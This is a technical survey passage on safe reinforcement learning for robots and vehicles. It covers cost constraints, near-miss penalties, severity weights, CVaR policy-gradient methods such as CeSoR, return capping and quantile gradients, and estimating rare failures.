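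Suppose a fall at the ravine has a cost of 1, everything else has a cost of 0, and the reward is still 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The expected cost is 0.02 for the ledge and 0 for the detour. The best policy always takes the ledge if the limit on expected cost is 0.02 or more, and always takes the detour if the limit is 0. If the limit is 0.01, the best policy takes each route with probability 0.5, which gives a mean return of 0.965.

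Many algorithms find such policies with a Lagrange multiplier λ. The agent maximises its return minus λ times the cost, while the algorithm raises λ when the cost exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise. For any limit between 0 and 0.02, the two routes balance at λ = 1.5. This is equivalent to scoring a fall at −1.5, which makes the routes' means equal. λ therefore acts as a severity weight that the algorithm computes from the limit.

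Zhang and Guo avoid the multiplier by scaling the reward instead. They add the cost so far to a learned estimate of the cost to come. If C is this total, they multiply the reward by

b^d/(b^d − 1) × (1 − b^(C − d)).

With b = 3 and d = 25, this factor is close to 1 for most of the range, 0.67 at C = 24, 0 at the limit of C = 25 and −2 at C = 26. The method needs positive rewards during the episode. It would not help a robot that receives only a terminal reward, because multiplying the 0 for a fall by any factor still gives 0, and a success whose last step is safe keeps its full reward of 1.

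A limit on expected total cost has another weakness, which is that it adds up unlike events. A 2% chance of a fall that costs 1 has the same expected cost as two scrapes per episode that cost 0.01 each. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that summed cost treats rare severe events as equal to frequent mild ones. They propose a measure called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). For each training episode, it takes the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps and divides it by the episode's length. It then takes the largest such fraction in each batch of episodes and averages over batches:

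EMCC = E[max over episodes in a batch of (longest unsafe run / episode length)].

In one illustration, two paths through a forbidden zone have similar total costs, but the longest run of unsafe steps is eight on one path and three on the other. If both episodes last 50 steps, these runs make up 0.16 and 0.06 of their episodes.

On the hardest version of the test task, constrained policy optimization (CPO) and WCSAC, the actor-critic that estimates CVaR, both averaged a cost of 0.11 per training step. In the last third of training, CPO had an EMCC of 0.20 and WCSAC had 0.50, so WCSAC's violations lasted much longer. After training, however, CPO's policy averaged a cost of 8.28 per episode, above the limit of 5, while WCSAC's had almost none. EMCC measures safety during training, which can differ greatly from the safety of the finished policy.

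EMCC also equates severity with duration. That is reasonable for a robot that lingers in a forbidden area, but not for a fatal fall, which can take one step. Eckel and colleagues use EMCC only to evaluate algorithms and leave a training objective based on it to future work.

### Costs that begin before the violation

Even limiting the expected total cost to zero does not reliably stop violations. In *AutoCost*, He, Zhao and Liu (2023) trained simulated robots to reach a goal or push a box to it while avoiding hazardous areas or pillars. Since costs were never negative, an expected total of zero would mean no violation in any episode. Yet CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, a standard multiplier method, kept violating the constraint after training had settled.

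He and colleagues attribute this to yes-or-no costs, which give the agent no signal until a violation happens. According to their appendix, however, only the pillar cost is strictly yes-or-no, and the hazard cost grows with depth inside the hazard. Both are still zero everywhere outside, so a robot at the very edge receives no penalty.

A stricter limit of −1 did not solve the problem. CPO stopped committing violations but earned much less reward, and PPO-Lagrangian hardly changed. The researchers then assigned a cost to every step that brought the robot closer to a hazard. With this cost, PPO-Lagrangian had almost no violations and earned good rewards, while CPO had none but performed poorly on the task.

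AutoCost searches for a better function automatically. It starts with 50 small neural networks, each with 41 parameters, which turn the robot's distance-sensor readings into an extra cost. It trains both algorithms with each candidate, keeps the 10% with the fewest violations, and alters them at random to produce the next generation. Once more than 10% of the candidates reach zero violations, it keeps those with the highest rewards.

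The winning function penalises near misses by adding a cost whenever the robot is next to a hazard. With this cost added to the original one, both algorithms reached zero violations in the training task and in three other combinations of task and obstacle. Both also succeeded with a car-like robot, but only PPO-Lagrangian succeeded with a four-legged robot, because CPO never learned to move usefully. The original cost fell to zero but the combined cost never did, because the agents still made mistakes in the buffer around the hazard.

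The extra cost term made the policies safer but lowered their rewards. A hand-made buffer three times the normal size also reached zero violations, but with much lower rewards than the cost function found by search. These results describe trained policies in one family of simulations. The robots violated the constraint while learning, and He and colleagues warn that other algorithms might need a more conservative cost function.

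### Time and distance at the closest approach

When obstacles move, distance alone is a poor guide to danger. A person walking away two metres from a drone is less of a threat than one running towards it from five. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Risk-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe Flight Through Dynamic Clutter*, therefore predict the closest approach. If p is an obstacle's position relative to the drone and v its relative velocity, and neither party changes course, they are closest after

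t = −(p · v)/(‖v‖² + ε)

seconds, where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The method limits t to the range from zero to a short planning horizon and computes the distance at that moment, d = ‖p + tv‖. The risk is then

e^(−αt) × (1 − d/r)^β if d < r, and 0 otherwise.

Here r is the sum of the drone's radius, the obstacle's radius and a safety buffer. A larger α makes distant dangers count for less. Mei and colleagues set β to 2, so the risk rises slowly at the edge of the buffer and steeply towards its centre.

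With r = 1 metre and, for illustration, α = 1, an obstacle on course for a direct hit in half a second has a risk of 0.61. One that will pass 0.5 metres away in the same time has a risk of 0.15. If both are two seconds away, the risks drop to 0.14 and 0.03. A direct hit two seconds away has about the same risk as a close pass half a second away, which is sensible because the drone can still avoid the hit.

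At each step, the reward subtracts a weighted penalty made up of the highest risk in any direction and a term that decays exponentially with the distance to the nearest obstacle. Part of the network learns to predict these same risk values from depth images, so the drone can estimate the risk in flight without knowing the obstacles' true speeds.

Mei and colleagues compared their drone with three earlier methods in simulated corridors. The table includes P2M, the strongest of the three in these settings. Clearance is the closest distance to an obstacle, measured only on successful flights.

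| Obstacles | Success, Mei and colleagues | Success, P2M | Clearance, Mei and colleagues | Clearance, P2M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 static, 10 moving | 95% | 90% | 0.43 m | 0.33 m |
| 15 static, 15 moving | 80% | 70% | 0.43 m | 0.14 m |
| 20 static, 20 moving | 65% | 60% | 0.40 m | 0.28 m |

Each setting had only 20 flights, so the differences in success amount to one or two flights. The clearances are better evidence that the drone had fewer near misses. In a separate test with 35 moving obstacles, success fell from 50% to 30% when the researchers removed the risk prediction. They do not report a version with only the penalty removed, so its contribution is unknown.

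The drone's reward contains no term for what it hits, so it treats a pedestrian and a cardboard box of the same size, on the same course, as equal risks. A penalty for closeness separates near misses from clean successes, but the designer still needs a severity scale for actual failures. The ledge example combines the two, with an illustrative return of −3 for a fall and a penalty of 0.1 for a slip.

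| Outcome | Pass or fail | Severity scale | Slip charge | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean success | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Near miss | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Harmless time-out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fall | 0 | −3 | −0.1 | −3.1 |

The slip penalty alone ranks a fall slightly below a time-out, but only because every fall on the ledge begins with a slip. A separate cost signal can penalize only falls or all slips, depending on which event triggers it.

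### Choosing the number for a fall

Nobody can measure how many time-outs are as bad as a fall, and published penalties vary widely. Porav and Newman subtract 1 per person, while *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases* (2025) gives −3,000 as an example of the large negative reward usually assigned to a collision. Neither figure is very informative without the other rewards in the task.

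In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) check such numbers by comparing a safe default, such as leaving the car parked, with a gamble between a successful trip and a crash. The crash probability at which both options have the same expected return is the highest risk that an agent maximizing the reward would accept. In the ravine example, the default is to stand still until time runs out, which returns 0.

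| Return for a fall | Highest fall rate at which crossing beats standing still | Mean, ledge | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 67% | 0.97 | Ledge |
| −1.5 | 40% | 0.95 | Tie |
| −9 | 10% | 0.80 | Detour |
| −99 | 1% | −1 | Detour |
| −999 | 0.1% | −19 | Detour |

If a successful crossing scores +1, doing nothing scores 0 and a fall scores −1.5, an agent maximizing expected reward will choose a crossing with almost a 40% chance of a fall over doing nothing. For the agent to refuse any crossing with more than a one in a thousand chance of a fall, the designer has to score a fall at −999.

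Knox and colleagues applied the test to nine published reward functions for driving. Seven gave a higher score to a drive that ends in a crash halfway through than to leaving the car parked. Even under the strictest of the nine, a policy would have been acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues roughly estimated that drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers do in the United States. All eight research teams that explained their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove satisfactorily.

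The choice of route at the ravine is less sensitive to the severity weight than the range of numbers suggests. The routes tie when a fall is 2.5 times as large a loss as a time-out, so two people who put that figure at 10 and at 1,000 would still choose the same route. The exact weight matters more when disasters are rarer. If the ledge led to a fall in only 0.005% of crossings, the routes would tie at 1,000 time-outs per fall. A cost limit lets people debate an acceptable accident rate instead, which is often easier to compare with human performance.

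### Rare, large penalties

An agent that usually receives 1 and occasionally −999 gets very noisy feedback. Estimating the ledge's mean return with a standard error of 0.015 takes about 87 crossings if a fall scores 0, and about 87 million if it scores −999. Roughly 200 crossings are enough to show that the ledge's mean is far below the detour's, so the robot can reject the ledge without that precision. But the noise hides smaller differences, such as the difference between a brisk and a slow crossing with the same risk of falling.

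Wang and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem. Their training curves fluctuated more when communication delays were short, and they attributed this to rewards that arrived rarely and in bursts. Porav and Newman describe a remedy from earlier work on automatic braking, which was to store past collisions and replay them during training so that the agent kept learning from them.

Large penalties can also teach an agent to do nothing. Early in training, almost every drive ends in a crash, so staying parked is the best available choice, and the agent may never gather the experience it needs to improve. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a reasonably good policy, or starting with a small collision weight and raising it to the value the designer intended as the driving improves.

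Penalties for closeness help because they give feedback far more often than collisions do. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), which uses a vision-language model to help judge driving situations, removed the collision penalty and trained an agent on the remaining shaping reward alone. The agent had the lowest rate of extreme collisions among the methods compared, although two others completed at least as much of their driving task. Frequent signals can evidently replace much of a rare penalty's effect, but only to the extent that the closeness measure tracks real danger.

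### Gaming the measure and working near the limit

A well-known problem with time-to-collision is that a car can follow one metre behind another without penalty if both travel at exactly the same speed, because it will never reach the car ahead. Wang and colleagues cover this case by adding a penalty for short distances. As printed, however, their formula wrongly penalises vehicles that are moving apart more than vehicles about to collide, because time-to-collision is negative when vehicles move apart. A working program presumably handles negative values separately.

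The closest-approach formula handles the tailgater correctly, because when the relative speed is zero, t is zero and d is the present distance. The drone's other term, for the distance to the nearest obstacle, has a different loophole. Its penalty is added at every time step, so a drone that flies past a pillar twice as fast on the same path receives half the total penalty, although a collision at that speed would be worse. Penalizing each episode once, for its most dangerous moment, would remove the incentive to fly faster. The agent's state would then have to include a record of the most dangerous moment so far, much as static CVaR requires a running budget.

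A closeness penalty can also discourage skilled driving, because racing drivers work near the limit of their tyres' grip and pass other cars with little room. *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) omits even the collision penalty, so that the car doesn't stay too far from other cars and the track's edge. As in the RACER simulations, a car that crashes loses only the reward it would still have earned, so a light bump counts the same as a serious collision.

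A buffer need not be wide, however. AutoCost selects for high rewards among the functions that already prevent violations, which is a direct way to find one that leaves room for skilled work. Eckel and colleagues regard brief contact with the boundary as useful during training, since it shows the agent where the boundary is. That argument holds when the boundary is a painted line on the floor, but not when it is the edge of a ravine. Near a ravine, a robot that recovers from every slip should receive a smaller penalty than one that falls after a fifth of its slips, so the penalty should depend on the chance of recovery as well as on the slip.

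### When a closeness cost changes the best policy

Knox and colleagues recommend that rewards measure outcomes rather than the means of achieving them. They found shaping rewards in published work, including one for keeping a distance from other vehicles, and warn that such terms can change which policy is best. At the ravine, if a fall scores −1, the ledge has a mean score of 0.96. A penalty of more than 0.1 per slip makes the detour the better route, even though the actual harm is the same.

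Shaping that preserves the ranking of policies avoids this, but it also cancels the penalty for near misses. If the robot at the ravine lost 0.5 for a slip and gained 0.5 for recovering, a near miss would again have a return of 1. He and colleagues tried a cost of this kind, equal to the previous distance from the hazard minus the current one. Without discounting, the total over an episode is the starting distance minus the final distance. When a robot brushes past a hazard and moves away again, the negative costs of the retreat cancel the positive costs of the approach. Neither algorithm reached zero violations with this cost, which the researchers attribute to its negative values, because they make a limit of zero meaningless.

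The designer has to decide whether a near miss is bad in itself. A slip that strains a joint or a close pass that frightens a cyclist does harm, so the true reward should include a penalty for it. If the near miss is only evidence of danger, a temporary penalty can speed up learning, provided the designer reduces it to zero before training ends. A permanent penalty counts the same risk twice, though it also protects against an overly optimistic estimate of the chance of recovery. Knox and colleagues advise reporting the true and the shaped return separately, which would show how much the permanent penalty reduces task performance.

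## The data cost of learning from the worst episodes

Rare, large penalties make feedback noisy even for an agent that maximises the mean return. Optimising CVaR also reduces the amount of useful data, because the most common method learns only from the worst α fraction of episodes.

### The CVaR policy gradient

A policy gradient method runs a batch of episodes, then adjusts the policy's parameters so that actions from good episodes become more likely. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor adapted the method to CVaR in 2015. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, give their estimate of the gradient, which for a batch of N episodes comes to

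(1/(αN)) × Σ (Rᵢ − q) × Gᵢ, summed over the episodes with Rᵢ ≤ q.

Here Rᵢ is the return of episode i, and q is the α-quantile of the returns in the batch. Gᵢ is the parameter change that would make the actions of episode i more likely. Since Rᵢ − q is never positive in this sum, every update works by making the actions of bad episodes less likely. Episodes with returns above q have no effect on the update.

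With 400 episodes and α = 0.05, only the worst 20 or so contribute to the update. At α = 0.01, only about four do. According to Greenberg and colleagues, this reduces sample efficiency by a factor of 1/α compared with training on the mean. Ties at q, the α-quantile of returns, reduce it further, because an episode whose return is exactly q contributes zero.

Suppose the robot at the ravine picks each route half the time and a fall scores −1. A typical batch of 400 episodes contains 4 falls, 10 time-outs and 386 successes. At α = 0.05, q is 1, so each fall has a weight of −2 and each time-out a weight of −1. The weights add up to −8 for the ledge and −10 for the detour, so the update moves the policy towards the ledge. At α = 0.03, q is 0, so only the four falls have any weight, and the update moves the policy towards the detour. Each update is right for its risk level, but the second does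 not use the other 396 episodes, including about 16 near misses.

### A limit for every method

Part of this cost is unavoidable. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, measure learning by regret, which adds up the gap between the best achievable CVaR and the CVaR of the current policy over K episodes. With S states, A actions and returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, they prove that every algorithm faces some tasks on which its regret grows at least as fast as

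√(SAK/α).

The average gap per episode is then proportional to √(SA/(αK)). To keep this gap the same as α shrinks, the number of episodes must grow in proportion to 1/α. Training at α = 0.05 takes 20 times as many episodes as training on the mean, and training at α = 0.01 takes 100 times as many.

Wang and colleagues also give an algorithm, CVaR-UCBVI, which adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. They prove that it achieves this rate, apart from logarithmic factors, when returns have a suitably continuous distribution. For other returns, such as the three possible values at the ravine, they guarantee only √(SAK)/α. That guarantee would require 400 times as many episodes at α = 0.05 as at α = 1, and 10,000 times as many at α = 0.01.

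*Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* (Chen, 2026) proves that the same algorithm achieves the better rate without the continuity condition. The proof starts from Rockafellar and Uryasev's objective, η − E[(η − R)+]/α. When returns cannot be negative, setting the threshold η to 0 gives an objective value of 0, so the chosen threshold must give at least 0. The expected shortfall, E[(η − R)+], is therefore at most α, apart from estimation error. Because the shortfall lies between 0 and 1, its variance cannot exceed its mean, so the variance is also at most about α. The earlier proof for general returns used a bound of 1 on this variance.

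The improvement applies only to the leading term of the bound, and the remaining terms still grow as 1/α. Under Chen's conditions, a task with 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps would need roughly ten trillion episodes at α = 0.05 before the leading term dominated. Such bounds are usually pessimistic, but this one is little help in predicting how a robot would do in its first 100,000 episodes.

### Tail barriers and blindness to success

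Unlike CVaR-UCBVI, the CVaR policy gradient doesn't favor rarely tried actions, and learning can stop altogether. Greenberg and colleagues define a tail barrier of width β as a stretch of identical returns that covers the worst β fraction of episodes. If β is greater than α, the quantile q equals this shared return. Every episode in the tail then has Rᵢ − q = 0, and the formula excludes episodes with returns above q, so the gradient is zero.

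The agent may still succeed in some episodes, but those successes never reach the optimiser. Greenberg and colleagues call this blindness to success. An unusually lucky batch can break the deadlock if so few of its episodes hit the barrier that q rises above it. They prove that the probability of this happening at least once in n updates is at most

n × exp(−2N(β − α)²).

The proof works one batch at a time. On average, a fraction 1 − β of episodes do better than the barrier, and the deadlock continues unless at least 1 − α of them do. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of such a large deviation. If it doesn't occur, the policy stays the same, so the next batch has the same chance of ending the deadlock. With N = 400 episodes per batch, α = 0.05 and β = 0.25, the chance of escape in a million updates is below one in ten million. Larger batches reduce that chance further because their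 averages vary less.

The bound is of little use for narrow barriers. At β = 0.10, with the other numbers unchanged, it exceeds 1 after eight updates. It also assumes that a zero gradient leaves the policy unchanged, but many optimisers carry over momentum from earlier updates. In the experiment below, that momentum was not enough to get the agent past the barrier.

Pass-or-fail rewards are especially exposed to this barrier because every failure returns 0. The width of the barrier is the failure rate, so at α = 0.05 the gradient is zero until the robot succeeds in more than 95% of episodes, which it seldom does early in training. After that, q is 1, each failure has a weight of −1 and each success has a weight of 0. On average, this gives the ordinary policy gradient multiplied by 1/α, so CVaR training either stalls or moves in the same direction as training on the mean.

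When the failure rate is close to α, whether a batch produces a gradient depends on chance. The detour fails in exactly 5% of episodes, so slightly more than half of all batches of 400 contain 20 or more time-outs. Those batches produce no gradient at α = 0.05, even though they contain the most failures.

Scoring a fall at −1 helps only if the robot falls often enough. If 2% of episodes end in falls and 60% in time-outs, q is 0 at α = 0.05, and the update discourages falls but does not encourage reaching the goal. Grading time-outs by the distance left to the goal would break the ties among them, but the designer would then have to decide how much an incomplete crossing matters compared with a fall.

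### The Guarded Maze

Greenberg and colleagues demonstrate the deadlock in a small maze with a short route and a long one. Reaching the goal earns 16 points, and each step deducts 1 point, up to a total of 32. The short route passes through a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes. The guard deducts a random number of points, drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 32. The agent cannot tell in advance whether it will meet the guard.

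The expected toll is 0.2 × 32 = 6.4 points, which is less than the extra points lost on the long route, so the short route has the higher mean. In the worst 5% of passages, however, the toll averages about 76 points, so the long route is better at α = 0.05.

The researchers trained each policy gradient agent for 250 updates of 400 episodes. At first, about 70% of episodes took the short route to the goal and about 10% took the long one. The CVaR agent learned to avoid the guard, and around the 15th batch up to half of its episodes reached the goal by the long route. None of these episodes was among the worst 5%, so the optimiser never received them.

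By then, in most batches, the agent reached neither the guard nor the goal in any of the worst 5% of episodes. These episodes all returned −32, so the gradient was zero. Most later changes in the policy came from the optimizer's leftover momentum. In the 30th batch, about 90% of episodes returned −32, so the tail barrier was far wider than α.

The table gives the final test results. CeSoR is Greenberg and colleagues' own method, and QR-DQN is the quantile-based distributional agent.

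| Method | Mean return | CVaR, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient on the mean | 4 | −63 |
| QR-DQN on the mean | 3 | −73 |
| CVaR policy gradient | −32 | −32 |
| QR-DQN, CVaR used only to choose actions after training | −32 | −39 |
| QR-DQN, CVaR used throughout | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR | 2 | −7 |

The CVaR agent scored better on CVaR than the agent trained on the mean, although it had learned never to reach the goal. Caution did not require giving up on the task, because a policy that took the long route had a far better tail than the risk-neutral agents and nearly the same mean. An engineer who compared only the first two agents could miss this. The distributional agents failed too, so learning a whole value distribution does not by itself prevent the problem.

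### Driving and server allocation

The same study includes a driving task in which a car follows an erratic leader for 30 seconds. At each of 20 decisions, the leader has a 0.2% chance of braking hard, so about 4% of episodes include hard braking. The original rewards did not include collisions, so the researchers added a penalty for each moment the cars overlapped. They set α to 0.01, which left four episodes per batch for the CVaR gradient.

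The plain CVaR agent did not learn to drive reasonably, and even its CVaR was worse than the mean-trained agent's. CeSoR reduced the average cost of the worst 1% of episodes by 28% compared with the baselines. It stayed further behind the leader, used the accelerator and brake less often, and avoided the rare accidents that the mean-trained agent had.

In another task, an agent rents servers to handle an hour of user requests, with a sudden peak in demand about once in 72 episodes. The plain CVaR agent learned a useful policy here, unlike in the maze, but it rented enough servers for a peak, eight, at all times instead of learning to respond to peaks. CeSoR usually rented five and added more when a peak arrived. At α = 0.01, CeSoR's CVaR cost was 17% lower than the plain CVaR agent's and 44% lower than the mean-trained agent's. Its average cost was 33% lower than the plain CVaR agent's and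 7% higher than the mean-trained agent's.

### Annealing and harder conditions

CeSoR (Cross-entropy Soft-Risk) changes both the risk level and the training conditions. It starts at a risk level of 1, which means training on the mean, and lowers it steadily to the target over the first 80% of training. At the start, no barrier can be wider than the risk level, so the optimiser receives successful episodes as well as failures.

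Annealing makes the agent less risk-averse until the risk level reaches its target. Suppose a fall at the ravine scores −1 and the target is α = 0.03, where the detour is better. The ledge is better at every risk level above 0.04, and CeSoR's schedule would stay above that for the first 79% of training. By then the robot might never try the detour, so it would have no detour episodes to learn from when the risk level fell. This happened in the Guarded Maze, where an agent with annealing alone settled on the short route.

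The second part of CeSoR compensates by making training conditions harder. After each batch, a sampler shifts settings such as the guard's probability and average toll towards those in the episodes with the lowest returns. At least 20% of episodes still use the original settings, in case the dangerous conditions change as the agent improves. The algorithm gives less weight to conditions it has made more common. Greenberg and colleagues prove that sampling exactly from the worst α of episodes would reduce the gradient's variance to at most α times its original value, which would make up for the lost data.

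Only the agent trained with both annealing and harder conditions learned the long route. Without annealing, the agent got stuck at the same barrier as before. The researchers credit the sampler with preserving risk aversion during annealing. With exact weights, however, oversampling would leave the average gradient unchanged. The researchers limited the weights to between 1/5 and 5, so conditions that were sampled very often in training count for more than they should. This may explain part of the extra caution.

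CeSoR needs a simulator or test site where someone can control at least some of the dangerous conditions. The designer must also know which settings to vary. For a robot on the ledge, these might be the wetness of the rock or the strength of the wind.

### Capping returns

In *Return Capping*, Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) keep every episode but reduce any return above a cap C to C. The agent maximises the mean of min(R, C), the clipped objective that follows from Bäuerle and Ott's method. Mead and colleagues prove that the policy that maximises it also maximises CVaR if C equals the VaR of the best CVaR policy. This holds because the best CVaR policy has the highest possible average return in the worst α fraction of episodes, and all its other episodes reach the cap, so no policy can do better in either part.

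The correct cap C is unknown at the start, so after each update the algorithm moves its cap part of the way towards the α-quantile of the latest returns. It also spreads the capped return over the episode by rewarding the agent at each step with the change in min(total reward so far, C), so further rewards add nothing once the total passes the cap.

Capping alone doesn't remove a tail barrier. If a beginner times out in nearly every episode at the ravine, the estimated cap is 0, so successes and time-outs both return 0. Mead and colleagues therefore set a minimum cap slightly above the CVaR of a policy that does nothing. With a fall scored as −1 and α = 0.03, the correct cap is also 0, so any higher minimum departs from the exact objective. A small departure is useful here because it rewards the robot for reaching the goal, and the detour remains the better route for any cap below 2/3.

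Capping also cannot make rare events common. At α = 0.03, all 400 episodes in the earlier batch would enter the update, but with a cap of 0 the 396 without a fall would all have the same return, so nearly all the information about danger would still come from the four falls. Capping helps more when the returns below the cap vary, as they do when the agent earns rewards along the way.

Mead and colleagues tested capping on a betting game in which the player starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning. Betting everything each time maximises the mean but leaves the player with nothing in 74% of games. The researchers report that capping consistently outperformed their baselines across their test tasks, which also included route planning for a car and two versions of the Guarded Maze.

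One objection to annealing is that the agent can get stuck at the best risk-neutral policy. Setting the minimum cap too high carries a similar risk, because a very high cap leaves the mean unchanged.

### Mixing with a risk-neutral policy

A driver on an empty road and a driver in heavy traffic need different amounts of caution. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, build on this idea by combining two policies:

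π(a|s) = w(s) × π′(a|s) + (1 − w(s)) × πⁿ(a|s).

The risk-neutral policy πⁿ learns from all stored episodes. The CVaR gradient trains the adjustable policy π′ and the weight w(s), which sets how often the agent uses π′ in state s. The risk-neutral policy leads the agent to some successes early on, which can raise returns in the tail above the barrier.

In a smaller version of the Guarded Maze, a square with a very noisy reward replaced the guard. Luo and colleagues gave the mixture a ready-made risk-neutral policy, and the mixture learned the long route, while the plain CVaR gradient failed again. The mixture gave its adjustable policy a high weight only near the start, where the routes divide.

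They also tested simulated robots on tasks where moving in one direction made the rewards noisy without changing their mean. With a four-legged robot and a two-legged runner, the plain CVaR agent stayed near the starting point, while the mixture moved away from the noise. These results are weaker than they look, because a later study by one of the same researchers found that policies could earn high returns while wandering near the start, and dropped both robots for that reason.

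The mixture suits the ravine, where the robot needs the same walking skills on either route and a risk-averse policy differs only in its choice at the fork. It helps less when caution should affect every movement, as when a car should drive more slowly throughout a journey. It also makes the agent less risk-averse early in training, when most of its useful behaviour comes from the risk-neutral policy.

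### Quantile gradients

Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, use the fact that CVaR is the average of VaR over all levels from 0 to α. VaR has a step-by-step equation similar to Bellman's. Their objective is

(1 − ω) × CVaR + ω × (average VaR for levels between 0 and α),

where ω is between 0 and 1. Both terms have the same value, so the exact objective is still CVaR. The difference is in how the algorithm estimates the gradient.

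A network learns the quantiles of future returns in each state. For each episode, the algorithm draws a starting level between 0 and α, then updates it after every step to match what the agent still has to earn. On the ledge, a starting level of 0.05 corresponds to a return of 1. After a slip, a return of 1 corresponds to level 0.2, because a fifth of the possible outcomes are now falls. The algorithm credits each action according to whether its outcome was above or below the relevant quantile, so good episodes also contribute.

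Luo and Delage compared several fixes, including the predictive CVaR policy gradient, a 2024 method by Kim and Min that weights rewards by the predicted chance of ending in the tail. They tested the methods on a maze, a lunar lander and a balancing pendulum, using only 20 episodes per update and ten training runs per method. At α = 0.1 in the maze, the plain CVaR gradient had two episodes per update to learn from. In the lander and pendulum tasks, the safe choice was to avoid an area with noisy rewards.

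| Method | Maze | Lander | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR policy gradient | No reasonable policy | Lower returns | Slow, but avoided the noise |
| Predictive CVaR policy gradient | Improved, then failed | No reasonable policy | High returns, did not reliably avoid the noise |
| Return capping | High returns, safe route in only some runs | High returns, less cautious | High returns, did not reliably avoid the noise |
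| Mixing | Not included | Slightly better than the CVaR gradient | Faster than the CVaR gradient |
| Quantile gradients | Safe route, learned quickly | Landed almost always on the safe side | High returns and avoided the noise |

Luo and Delage gave return capping the correct cap in the maze, so errors in estimating the cap cannot explain the unsafe runs. But they designed both the winning method and the comparison, and they replaced Mead and colleagues' update rule for capping with a simpler one. They left out CeSoR because it needs control over the environment.

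Quantile gradients need no such control and do not deliberately reduce risk aversion during training. However, Luo and Delage do not know whether the quantile part converges from an arbitrary starting point. They can still reduce ω to zero late in training so that only the CVaR gradient remains. Their derivation also assumes continuous returns, so it doesn't cover pass-or-fail rewards.

### Predictive CVaR Q-learning

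Q-learning estimates the value of each action in each state and updates these estimates after single steps. Kim and Min (2026), in *Predictive CVaR Q-Learning*, apply it to states that include Bäuerle and Ott's running budget, written here as y. The algorithm learns two functions of the state, budget and action:

- g is the probability that the remaining return is y or less, which means that the episode ends in the tail.
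- f is the average remaining return, with every episode that ends above the tail counted as zero.

At the start of an episode, when y equals η, the expected shortfall is ηg − f. The equation for f adds g × r at each step, so it weights each reward by the probability that the episode ends in the tail. Kim and Min argue that these weighted rewards are less noisy than a single reward at the end, partly because a probability is easier to learn than the size of a rare loss.

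If a fall scores −1 and the budget is −0.5, g is 0.02 at the start of the ledge and 0.2 just after a slip, so a well-trained g would pick out near misses, as a value distribution does. But the step-by-step rewards help little at the ravine because r is zero until the episode ends. The theory also requires that no single return have a positive probability, which rules out pass-or-fail rewards.

To reduce blindness to success, the agent starts each training episode with a budget drawn at random from around its current best estimate. With a high budget it behaves as if it were maximising the mean, and with a low one it avoids only the worst outcomes. The spread of the budgets shrinks to zero during training.

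Kim and Min tested the method at α = 0.1 on a three-stage decision problem and a grid with obstacles.

| Task | Risk-neutral policy, CVaR | Predictive CVaR Q-learning | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision problem | 1.96 | 2.45 | 2.50 |
| Grid with obstacles | −58.37 | −55.84 | −53.34 |

The method closed about 90% of the gap in the decision problem and half of it in the grid. An older form of CVaR Q-learning was less stable in both. But the grid agent started from functions pretrained on a risk-neutral policy's episodes. Without this pretraining, it settled on poor behaviour even with random budgets, so the budgets alone did not cure blindness to success. They did make learning faster and more consistent once the agent had a good start. Both tasks were small enough to store every value in a table, and Kim and Min leave neural networks to future work.

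An earlier paper, *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (Keramati and colleagues, 2020), tried to reduce the data needed by using optimistic exploration. Luo and colleagues note that Keramati's agent chooses each action by its CVaR from the current state, and that this rule can miss the best policy for the whole episode.

### Risk during training

Temporary risk-taking is harmless in a simulator, but it can destroy a real robot. If a robot used CeSoR's schedule at the ravine for 100,000 episodes and took the ledge until the risk level fell below 0.04, it would fall about 1,600 times. Mixing, random budgets and pretraining on a risk-neutral policy's episodes also expose the agent to such risks, unless the designer already has suitable data. Return capping and quantile gradients avoid planned risk-taking, but the agent still has to learn from the falls that occur.

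A designer can use a simulator to find a policy that reaches the goal safely, then train that policy on the real machine with full risk aversion from the start. Starting with this policy raises the worst returns above the barrier before real training begins. The initial policy has to be cautious, because in the Guarded Maze, starting from the mean-trained policy only reinforced the short route. None of these methods can learn from a type of disaster that never appears in the data.

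## Estimating disasters too rare to sample

Suppose engineers improve the ledge until the robot falls in only 1 crossing in 100,000. The chance of seeing no falls in 10,000 crossings is then 0.99999^10,000, or about 90%. When that happens, any mean, CVaR or value distribution estimated only from the observed returns omits the risk of falling. More data would not fully solve this for a quantile critic, because it cannot represent probabilities below a certain minimum.

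An agent must complete about 300,000 crossings without a fall to show with 95% confidence that it falls less than once per 100,000 crossings. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) reports the same problem with a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would need about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, more than the training took.

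Near misses are more frequent than disasters, so they can help estimate how rare a disaster is. Measuring how bad each slip was is more useful than just counting slips, because the share of slips that end in a fall is unknown until someone has seen a fall. If slides of 20 cm are much rarer than slides of 10 cm, and slides of 30 cm are rarer still, the pattern suggests how rare a slide over the edge would be.

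### Extrapolating from slides to falls

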